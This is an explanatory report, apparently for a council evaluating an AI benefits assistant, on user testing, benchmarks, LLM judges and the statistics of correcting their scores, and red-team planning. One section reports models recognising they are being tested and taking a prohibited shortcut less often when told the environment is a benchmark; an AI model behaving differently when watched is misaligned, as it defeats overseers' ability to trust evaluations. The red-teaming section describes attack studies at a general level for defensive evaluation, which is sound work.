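In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in everyday medical situations. Three doctors had written ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each. The five choices ranged from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms.

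The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups could talk to a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) as much as they liked. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each person dealt with up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the conditions they had considered. This gave 600 responses per group.

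The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, 60 times per model per scenario.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer included one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
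| Participant chose the best course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

People using a model did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and did worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, with a 95% interval from 1.45 to 2.13.

Much of the loss came between the second and third rows of the table. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Participants then had to choose among them, and 38.7% of the conditions in their final answers were correct, which is little better than picking at random.

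Part of the earlier loss came from what people typed. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the participant supplied more later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

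The models' exam scores were largely unrelated to how well their users did. The researchers compared the two using 236 MedQA questions on the same conditions as the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions, but its users succeeded less than 20% of the time.

Simulated users were not much better at predicting how real people would do, so replacing user testing with a second chatbot is risky. The researchers had a language model play the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients chose the best course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the rates for real participants. They also behaved too uniformly: in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose the wrong one. Their results were weakly related to those of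 real people for the course of action and unrelated for conditions.

The study has limits. Participants were paid £2.25 to role-play, and someone with a real headache might try harder or panic. The data come from August to October 2024, and today's models are far more capable. They may ask for missing facts more often, and Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks. A new trial would need to test whether people who use them also do better. The researchers planned the human experiment and its analysis in advance, but added the tests of models alone later.

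The most useful part for the council is where the information got lost. An officer writing a test question includes the son's age and income because the stored answer depends on them, but a resident types only "My son has moved back in". The assistant could score 95% on the officers' questions and leave many residents with the wrong idea because it never asked for these details, or because it put the important condition third in a list.

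### Inconsistency behind an average

Two systems with the same average score can also fail in different ways. Suppose two assistants each answer 90% of questions correctly. The first always gets the same 10% wrong, while the second has a 10% chance of error each time it answers. If two people ask the same question, the first assistant will be right both times or wrong both times, but there is an 18% chance that the second will give one of them a right answer and the other a wrong one.

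The first is also easier to fix, as the Princeton University researchers noted when they argued for repeated runs. They divide reliability into four parts: consistency, robustness to changes in wording or conditions, the ability to predict when an answer will be wrong, and the severity of errors.

Accuracy does not measure the last two. Most of the agents in the Princeton tests could not distinguish the tasks they would complete from the ones they would fail, so a deployer could not rely on them to pass difficult cases to staff. The council's separate list of serious errors covers severity.

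The right threshold also depends on whether a person checks the answer before it is used. The Princeton researchers suggest that an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable for helping a person who checks its work, but inadequate when it acts alone. The council might accept such an assistant for its phone staff before putting it on its website.

### Models that recognise tests

Another threat to external validity is that models now often recognise when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese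 models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as much as American models within a few months.

A model that recognises a test does not always behave differently, and when it does, it may look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared safety tests of AI agents with similar situations in real use. All six models succeeded less often in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose did, and correct and incorrect descriptions of that purpose moved the results in opposite directions.

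A small experiment suggests that a newer model may behave differently when told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation designed to tempt it into taking a shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the previous version. The experiment covered only one situation, and the author calls the work very tentative.

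Buyers rarely get enough information to correct for changes in a model's behaviour when it thinks it is being tested. In 43% of transcripts from its audits, Anthropic found signs that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company says little about how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

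A model is less likely to detect that it is being tested when the test is an ordinary benefit question, especially one in a resident's own words, than when it is a scenario staged to elicit misbehaviour. After launch, council officers can mark a sample of real answers by the same rubric and compare the score with the one from the pre-launch test.

### What public benchmarks are good for

Despite these faults, public benchmarks are a sensible place to start. Someone else has already written the questions and the marking program, so a buyer pays little beyond the cost of running the model, and often nothing if the scores are public. Everyone can use the same questions, so results can be compared across suppliers, unlike results from each buyer's private test. Other people can also inspect the questions and find mistakes, as happened with SWE-bench Verified.

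Low scores are often more useful than high ones. Contamination and selective reporting push scores up, so a model that does badly despite both probably has a real weakness. A model that can't answer a complete, carefully worded question about benefits is unlikely to do better when half the facts are missing. In the medical study, the models did better on almost every measure when tested alone than when people used them.

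A low score can still understate a model's ability if the marking is wrong, the provider is running the model badly, or the model answered as if the test had a different purpose, as in Hsu and Arnesen's results. Before dropping a model, the council should read some of its failed answers. It could then use public scores to cut ten candidates to three and spend its own effort on those.

### Sealed, fresh and local tests

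Keeping test questions secret can help limit contamination. NIST announced a programme that does this, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), on 27 July 2026. Developers submit models voluntarily, and NIST runs them on data that the developers cannot see or use for training. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme will grow in four phases, starting with a limited number of outside models and tasks.

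In *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*, Bordoloi (2026) explains that organisations can also submit their own datasets and tasks and get back an assessment of how leading models perform on them. A group of councils might find that attractive once NIST adds language tasks, which it plans to do later. AITE starts with models that interpret images in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

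Keeping the test data secret protects the answers but does not solve the other problems. Outsiders cannot check the questions for flaws, so buyers have to trust NIST's checks. According to PYMNTS, NIST warns that AITE's early results come from few datasets and should not be taken as predictions of performance across all real uses. A published result also does not mean that the government has approved a product.

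Testers can instead keep writing new questions. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Burnham describes an extreme version of this from Epoch AI, a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. All were unsolved in August 2026, so no training data from before then could contain the solutions. Each problem is stated in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and an AI system has to prove or disprove it within a fixed budget.

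Few subjects allow this, because testers usually need to know the right answer before they can mark one. New questions also stop being new once people publish the solutions. If the questions keep changing, a score may rise from March to September only because the September questions were easier. Testers can check for this by reusing some earlier questions in each round.

Each time housing benefit rates change, the officers can write new test questions about the amounts and supply the new guidance. A model that answers from its training data instead of the guidance will give the old figure, and the council will find the error before residents do.

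A test built from the council's own cases is the best guide to how a system will perform in its service. Officers can take recent enquiries and remove names and other personal details, without correcting spelling mistakes or filling in missing facts. Where an enquiry lacks a fact needed to answer it, they should mark a request for that fact as correct. Such a test takes time to write, and the people who sent the old enquiries may differ from those who will use a website. Sending the questions to a supplier's servers also reveals them to the supplier, so the contract should forbid the supplier to train on them.

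Bean and colleagues recommend testing with real users before any deployment in healthcare, and the council could run a small version of their study. It might ask 200 people to act out written scenarios, 100 with the assistant and 100 with the council's existing web pages, and record whether each person knows what to report afterwards. With groups of that size, the margin of error on the difference could be as large as 14 percentage points. The council would miss a modest benefit or harm, but it would notice a fall like the one from 95% to under 35%.

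## Using a language model to grade answers

A council that writes its own test also has to mark the answers. If an officer needs three minutes per answer, marking 400 answers from each of two models takes 40 hours, and the officer has to repeat the work whenever the council changes the prompt, the documents or the model. An LLM judge can mark the answers much faster. Testers also use LLM judges to score red-team attacks.

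A judge model makes mistakes, and they often push scores in one direction. Adding more test questions narrows the margin of error but doesn't remove that bias. The council therefore has to grade some answers by hand to measure how often the judge is wrong.

### What goes into the prompt

A judge's prompt usually contains the question, the answer to grade, the criteria and the format for the verdict. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, gave two judges a rubric covering correctness, instruction following, relevance and completeness, clarity, and any limits on the writing. Each judge returned a whole-number score from 0 to 100, and the prompt included a guide to each 20-point band.

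For the resident whose son has moved back in, the council's prompt to the judge would include the question, the assistant's answer, the passage on non-dependants and the rubric. The judge would answer yes or no to each criterion, and a program would turn the replies into a pass or a fail. The prompt should also ask for reasons. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025), a review of automatic scoring methods, cites evidence that judges agree better with people when they have to explain their ratings. The review also warns that two prompts about the same quality can produce different scores, so the council should use its tuning questions to settle the judge's prompt.

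*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to set up a judge. It can score a single answer, pick the better of two answers, or grade an answer using a reference answer. Comparing two answers can reveal small differences that separate scores would miss. But the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of models, and the council can't tell from a comparison whether either model is good enough for residents. Single scores can show this and suit a pass mark, though they are more likely to shift if the judge changes.

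Giving the judge a reference answer helps because a wrong answer can otherwise mislead it. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to grade answers to mathematics questions, including some it could solve when asked separately, and it accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials. Telling it to work out its own solution before grading cut the failures to 6. Having it solve the problem in a separate step, then showing it that solution as a reference, cut them to 3. The council can use a better reference than the model's own solution, because its officers have already written a correct answer to each question.

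### Agreement with people

Zheng and colleagues also ran the study that made LLM judges popular. Six models answered MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from writing to mathematics. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers. On the opening questions, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human grader 85% of the time, while two human graders agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

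GPT-4 therefore agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. But its agreement with people was around 70% when the models being compared were closely matched, and almost 100% when one was much better. A council choosing between two good models faces the harder case, where the models are closely matched.

Percentage agreement is also a poor guide when most answers are good. Suppose the officers take 200 of the assistant's answers at random and mark them without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge then marks the same answers:

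| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Officers pass** | 160 | 5 | 165 |
| **Officers reject** | 14 | 21 | 35 |
| **Total** | 174 | 26 | 200 |

The judge and the officers agree on 181 answers, or 90.5%. A judge that passed everything would score 82.5% without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

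The officers pass 82.5% of the answers and the judge passes 87%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both pass an answer 71.8% of the time (0.825 × 0.87) and both reject it 2.3% of the time (0.175 × 0.13). Chance agreement is therefore 74%, and kappa is (0.905 − 0.7405)/(1 − 0.7405), or 0.63. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

This judge passed 14 of the 35 bad answers, so it missed 40% of the failures the council most wants to find, even though 0.63 counts as "substantial" agreement under a common convention. The council should also look at the sensitivity and specificity from the same table. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes (160 of 165, or 97%), and specificity is the share of bad answers that it rejects (21 of 35, or 60%).

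*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) reports an extreme case. One of its judge's tasks was to check whether a model had accurately described the code it had written. The judge agreed with a human grader on 102 of 105 sampled responses (97%), but it had passed all 105, including the three with inaccurate descriptions, so kappa was zero. Three failures are too few to estimate specificity. A council whose assistant rarely fails will have to mark many answers before it knows how well the judge catches mistakes.

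Language models used as judges may often miss failures. *Faithfulness metric fusion* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) cites several studies in which judges too readily rated a text as faithful.

Recent language models can judge answers well. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol agreed with human annotators on 90% to 93% of answers from four leading models, with kappas between 0.82 and 0.88. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports kappas of 0.77 to 0.84 between judges and the combined verdict of five experts, which is within the range it found between pairs of experts. That comparison is useful because we can hardly expect a judge to agree with people more than they agree with each other. The council should have two officers mark some of the same answers, and clarify the rubric where they disagree.

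Results still vary widely by task. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found agreement with experts ranging from 66% to 96% across 13 studies. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) covers chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Kappa, a measure of agreement, ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 across its criteria. Agreement was highest on whether the reply failed to refer the user to help and lowest on whether the reply embellished. The council can expect a similar gap between "tells the resident to report the change" and "explains the rules clearly", and should check each criterion separately.

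A judge that does well on one public benchmark may do badly on another. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on three benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench, where the human verdicts are preferences, but came 20th on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. Kappas on JudgeBench, which is closer to the council's task, ranged from 0.27 to 0.88.

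### Position, length and style

A language model comparing two answers can favour one because of its position in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested this by generating pairs of similar answers and showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict for 65% of pairs, and Claude-v1 for only 24%. The test was deliberately hard, and some pairs were almost impossible to tell apart.

Norman and colleagues measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of wins that went to the answer shown first. Because each pair appeared in both orders, an unbiased judge would score zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.002, while the small model Qwen 3 8B scored 0.192, which means one position won about 69% of the time. Newer and larger models were generally less biased, but GPT-5.4 scored 0.083.

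The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Any other result counts as a tie. In a large test, the council could instead choose the order at random for each pair, which needs half as many judgements and evens out the bias on average. Position bias does not arise when the judge sees one answer at a time.

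Length bias is the tendency to reward longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing. To test for it, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the same list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. For all 21 judges in the 2026 tests, an answer's extra length had almost no correlation with its chance of winning. But Norman and colleagues used only one prompt for comparing pairs, so the council should still try a few padded answers on its own judge. Specific yes-or-no criteria probably help too, since an answer can't meet the same criterion twice by repeating a correct statement.

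The evidence that judges favour their own writing is less clear. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and Zheng and colleagues had too little data to tell whether the effect was real. Oliva and colleagues list a bias towards familiar text among the problems identified in later research.

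This bias matters if the council's judge comes from the same supplier as model A. The officers can check for it by marking answers from both models themselves and comparing the judge's errors on each. If the judge passes 40% of A's bad answers but only 20% of B's, its scores favour A. The council can also grade everything again with another company's judge. A change in the ranking could mean that the first judge is biased or that the second is simply worse. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) used two judges, Claude Opus 4.6, which agreed with people 87% of the time, and GPT-5.4, which agreed 81% of the time.

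Several judges can vote, and *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) cites earlier work in which such panels reduced the biases of individual judges. In the psychosis study, three judges had kappas of 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75 against the human consensus, and their majority vote had a kappa of 0.74. The panel did about as well as the best judge but needed roughly three times as many model calls. For a tester who did not know which judge was best, it would have avoided the risk of choosing a worse one.

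Running the same judge repeatedly does not provide that protection. Tiwari had two small, older models grade 300 answers three times each. One gave 97% of the answers the same score all three times, but its scores correlated at only 0.28 with the human average and were 23 points too high. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge but also had the worst position bias.

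### Correcting the pass rate

The judge now grades the assistant's answers to a separate set of 400 questions and passes 352 of them, or 88%. Some of those passes are bad answers, and some of the rejected answers are good. The observed pass rate is:

observed = true pass rate × sensitivity + (1 − true pass rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true pass rate = (observed + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

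Correcting the judge's 88% pass rate for its 97% sensitivity and 60% specificity gives (0.88 + 0.60 − 1)/(0.97 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.48/0.57, or about 84%. The assistant therefore fails on about 16% of questions, rather than the 12% implied by the judge's grades.

Of the 400 answers, about 337 are good and 63 are bad. The judge passes 352 answers, 327 of them good and 25 bad. It rejects the other 48, of which about 38 are real failures and 10 are false alarms. Officers who read only the rejected answers would miss the 25 bad answers that passed, so they should also read a sample of the passes.

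The formula comes from 1970s research on disease screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges and show that the raw score can be wrong in either direction. This judge's raw score is too high when the true pass rate is below 93% and too low when it is above. An assistant that was right 98% of the time would score about 96%, because the judge would wrongly reject more answers than it wrongly accepted.

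An imperfect judge also makes differences look smaller. This judge's raw score changes by only 0.57 points for each point of real change, so a true difference of 10 points between two versions of the assistant would appear as 5.7.

### The uncertainty in a corrected score

The 97% and 60% are themselves estimates from 200 hand-marked answers, and only 35 of those were bad. The standard error of the corrected score has to include three sources of uncertainty:

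sqrt(p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × spec(1 − spec)/b + t² × sens(1 − sens)/g)/(sens + spec − 1)

Here p is the observed pass rate on n test answers, t is the corrected pass rate, and b and g are the numbers of bad and good answers in the hand-marked sample. For the council, the standard error is about 4.2 points, so the 95% interval is 84% plus or minus 8 points. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments that make the interval more accurate for small samples. With these adjustments, the council's interval is roughly 75% to 92%.

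Dividing by 0.57 makes the error from every source almost twice as large. A judge with 55% sensitivity and 55% specificity would have a divisor of 0.10, which would make the error ten times as large and the corrected score almost useless.

The officers' marks alone give a better estimate. The officers passed 82.5% of a random sample of 200 answers, with a margin of error of 5.3 points. The corrected score would have a margin of about 6 points even if the judge graded an unlimited number of answers. Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real judges. On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, none of the seven judges they tested gave a more precise result than spending the same human effort on direct grading. GPT-4.1-mini did give a more precise result on an easier benchmark.

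Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same marks. It starts with the officers' pass rate and uses the judge only to adjust it. A version that Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends has this form:

estimate = officers' pass rate + w × (judge's pass rate on the test − judge's pass rate on the hand-marked sample)

The judge passed 88% of the test answers and 87% of the hand-marked ones, which suggests that the assistant did slightly better on the test. The weight w sets how much of that difference to add to the officers' figure of 82.5%. It is larger for a better judge and near zero for a useless one. The best weight here is about 0.5, so the estimate is 82.5 + 0.5 × (88 − 87), or 83%.

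| Method | Pass rate | 95% margin |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge's raw score on 400 answers | 88% | ±3.2 points |
| Corrected for sensitivity and specificity | 84% | ±8.1 points |
| Officers' marks on 200 answers | 82.5% | ±5.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 83% | ±4.5 points |

The raw score has the smallest margin but is the only one of the four that is biased. The other three are consistent with each other, and the council would do best to report 83%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two correction methods mathematically and identifies when prediction-powered inference has the lower variance.

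Prediction-powered inference requires the hand-marked answers to be similar to the test answers. If the officers had marked answers from an earlier, worse version of the assistant, the pass rate of those answers would pull the estimate down. Lee and colleagues show that the sensitivity and specificity formula could still work, provided the judge makes errors at the same rates on both sets. It is therefore useful when the council has old marks and cannot afford new ones. With either method, the officers must not use the judge's verdicts to choose which answers to mark, unless the calculation allows for it. If they marked only rejected answers, for example, the judge's specificity would look perfect.

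### Comparing two models with one judge

A judge's error rates on one model's answers may not hold for another's, so using the same correction for both can make a comparison less accurate. Fiedler tested this on two small models answering biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at spotting Gemma's wrong answers than Qwen's. The judge's raw scores put Gemma 13 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

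Prediction-powered inference with a separate sample for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of a 15-point lead was too high. No method worked well, because the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Fiedler advises reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, and making weaker claims when they are poor or differ much between models. The council should therefore have its officers mark some answers from both A and B. If they can mark only a few dozen from each, it may be better for them to mark both models' answers to the same questions and use the paired calculation without a judge.

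### Keeping the judge the same

The judge's version, prompt and settings must stay fixed throughout a comparison. For example, two versions of the assistant might both have a true pass rate of 84%. In March, the council grades one version with a judge that accepts 97% of good answers and rejects 60% of bad ones, and gets 88%. By June, the supplier has updated the judge, which now rejects 90% of bad answers and still accepts 97% of good ones. The council grades the other version and gets 83%, five points lower, only because the judge has become more accurate.

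Norman and colleagues warn that suppliers can make such changes without announcing them. The council should ask for a dated version of the judge that the supplier promises not to alter, and record that version with every result. It should also set the judge's temperature to zero. Norman and colleagues cite studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at a temperature of zero, but as little as 70% at a temperature of 1.

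If the supplier withdraws the old version of the judge, the officers can run the new one on the 200 stored answers, calculate its sensitivity and specificity from the marks they already have, and then use it to regrade the stored test answers from both versions of the assistant. Running the current judge on those 200 answers every month would also reveal an unannounced update, because verdicts that had been stable would start to change.

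## How a red-team exercise is planned and run

The council's test questions cover only what its officers thought to ask. Once the assistant is public, residents will ask things nobody expected, and a few people will try to make it misbehave. In a red-team exercise, testers play both kinds of user.

### Origins in the military and computer security

By the 1960s, the US military was using the term "red team" for a group that modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union, while a "blue team" represented the United States. Computer security specialists later adopted the idea, as *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) explains.

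Two studies from 2022 describe early red-team exercises on language models, one using people as attackers and the other using a program. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic hired 324 US crowdworkers, who are paid to do small tasks online, to try to get an AI assistant to say harmful things. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. This gave workers two chances per turn to find a harmful reply, and gave Anthropic data for training safer models. The workers made 38,961 attacks, but about 50 people made roughly 80% of them. Those people averaged more than 600 attacks each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30, so the attacks reflect the ideas of far fewer people than the total of 324 suggests.

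*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) describes a DeepMind experiment in which one language model wrote 500,000 questions for a chatbot. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%) as offensive. When the researchers trained the question-writing model to provoke more offensive replies, the rate rose above 40%, but the model mostly repeated one type of question that worked, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible".

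Interest in AI red teaming grew quickly after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025).

### Benchmarks and penetration tests

A red-teamer reads each reply and adapts the next attempt, whereas a benchmark's questions are fixed. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, a paper on Microsoft's experience, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) point out that safety benchmarks measure kinds of harm that are already defined. Red teaming takes more human effort but can reveal new kinds of harm, which testers can then write benchmark questions about.

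Many exercises aim only to show that a failure can happen. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) calls this use an "existence proof". If a tester gets the assistant to reveal a claimant's address once, the council has to act, whatever the attack success rate (the share of attempts that succeed).

In a penetration test, security experts look for weaknesses in a computer system. A security red team imitates a particular adversary, with the same aims and resources. For generative AI, red teaming also covers harm that doesn't involve a break-in. The council's web server could pass a penetration test even if the assistant told residents not to report a rise in income.

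### Choosing the harms and the attackers

Microsoft's AI Red Team starts from a possible harm and works back to the ways someone could cause it. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that this produces more useful results than starting from a list of attacks. The harm depends on the use as well as the model, so the same model is riskier when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing.

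The council might begin with three harms: a resident loses money, a stranger learns someone's personal details, or the assistant sends people to a scammer. It then asks who could cause each one, which might include a fraudster, a former partner looking for an address, and a teenager who wants a funny screenshot. The list should also include a well-meaning resident who asks an unclear question. Microsoft's team thinks harmful output is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when an attacker does so on purpose.

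Security teams write down each attacker's goals, resources and likely methods in a threat model. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) recommends making the threat model as specific as possible and starting with the most likely and most damaging attacks. It cites criticism of AI red teams for extracting content that anyone could find with a web search. For example, an attacker gains nothing by tricking the council's assistant into reciting public guidance.

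Feffer and colleagues' 2024 review lists planning questions. Before the exercise, the council would record which version of the system it is testing, which filters are on, how much risk it will accept and what would count as success.

### Choosing the testers

The council's benefit officers know which mistakes cost residents money, its security staff know how outsiders get into systems, and claimants know how people really ask for help. The council should pay some claimants to take part, including disabled people and people who speak little English, because officers may not anticipate the difficulties these claimants face.

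Some testers should come from outside the project. Feffer and colleagues (2024) warn that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release, because it has a conflict of interest, while outsiders may recommend blocking it but lack the power to do so. The council can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance which findings would delay the launch. According to *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), colleagues from across government tried to break GOV.UK Chat during internal phases, before GDS showed it to a dozen users and then invited 1,000. Neighbouring councils could similarly lend each other testers.

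Red teams also need to consider which languages to test in. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Although the later stages of training used only English, refusals and resistance to attack carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't know whether this holds for languages with less text available for training, so a council with many Somali-speaking residents should test in Somali.

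Red teaming can be upsetting. Ganguli and colleagues warned their crowdworkers about sensitive content and let them choose topics within their own tolerance. Most reported enjoying the task. A council tester who spends a day pretending to face eviction should be able to stop at any time and have someone to talk to.

### Setting access, time and rules

Testers can start with the web page residents will use. In a second round, the council can give them the retrieval logs and the assistant's instructions, which would help them find weaknesses faster and trace each failure to a component.

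The time testers have affects which failures they find. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, crowdworkers and members of the public spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task and tended to repeat attacks that worked easily. Some harder areas may have gone untested. The council could assign each tester a subject for the morning and let them choose their own in the afternoon.

Sinha and colleagues advise agreeing on "rules of engagement" before testing starts. The council's rules might forbid using real claimants' data, put its other computer systems out of bounds, and name the person to call about a serious finding. The council also needs written permission from the model's supplier, because suppliers' terms often don't protect good-faith security testers. Researchers studying red-team instructions asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models, got no reply,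 and left those models out of the study.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the wording of red-team instructions can change the results. The researchers reviewed 228 exercises and methods, then rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions. A program followed each version to attack five models, making 22,500 attacks in total. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions gave examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The success rate was 15.1% when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they left it undefined. Other differences between the five original sets may explain part of these gaps, and human testers may react differently. The council could give some testers a broad brief and others a narrow one, and keep both briefs with the results.

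### Recording attempts and rating severity

Microsoft's team describes each finding by the system, the actor, the technique, the weakness and the impact. One of the council's records might read: "Version 3; worried resident; asked for a yes or no without giving the son's income; retriever missed the page on non-dependants; resident fails to report the change and has to repay money." The tester also saves the whole conversation, including the retrieved passages. GDS found that reading such logs systematically was central to identifying problems in GOV.UK Chat.

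Testers should record failed attempts as well as successful ones, so that others can tell which areas they covered. They should repeat successful attempts several times, because an answer that appears once in 20 runs may need to be handled differently from one that appears every time.

The council then rates each failure by how much damage it could do, how many people it could affect and how easily it happens. It should write the scale before the exercise, like its other targets:

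| Severity | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Shows one resident's details to another | Stop testing with real users and delay launch |
| High | Tells a resident not to report a change that affects payment | Fix and retest before launch |
| Medium | Refuses an ordinary question about rent arrears | Fix by an agreed date |
| Low | Writes a silly poem after repeated requests | Record and review |

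All six exercises in the 2024 review found harmful or risky behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. Some of the fixes may have been good enough, but the developers reported too little for outsiders to tell.

### Fixing, retesting and regression tests

The fix should depend on the cause. If the retriever missed a page, the council can change the search or the page's headings. If the model didn't use a passage it was given, the engineers may need to change its instructions or choose another model. Some faults have nothing to do with the model. In one Microsoft operation, the weakness was an outdated video-processing component, which the product team updated and isolated from the network.

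Many weaknesses in language models have no complete fix. Sinha and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, so that an attacker who gets past one still meets another. GDS likewise accepts in *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) that no system can be completely secure against deliberate misuse.

Testers then retry the attack, along with variations the engineers haven't seen, because a fix that blocks only the original wording would otherwise pass. One clean run is weak evidence. If an attack worked one time in ten before the fix, a single retest would come back clean 90% of the time even if the fix did nothing. The council would need 29 clean runs in a row to reduce the chance of passing a useless fix to below 5%.

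Each failure then becomes a regression test, which stores the setup, the messages and a description of acceptable behaviour. The council reruns the test whenever it changes the model, the instructions, the filters or the documents, because a later improvement can easily bring back an old fault. GDS is considering showing the first part of an answer before the model has written the rest, but notes in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* that it would first have to redesign some of its safety guardrails.

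The regression set also needs harmless questions that resemble the attacks. If engineers block every message that mentions fraud, a resident can no longer ask how to report it.

Microsoft used several rounds of attack and repair on its Phi-3 models. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that continuous collaboration between attackers and defenders may work better than a single exercise, because a repair can introduce a new risk.

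### People and programs as testers

Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. Paying for the whole dataset at those rates would have cost very roughly $60,000 to $75,000. Each extra automated attempt costs much less, but people still have to check the results. Perez and colleagues' classifier flagged 18,444 replies, which would take more than 300 hours to read at one minute each. The LLM judges in Microsoft's tools work well for simple checks like spotting hate speech, but Bullwinkel and colleagues find them less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine.

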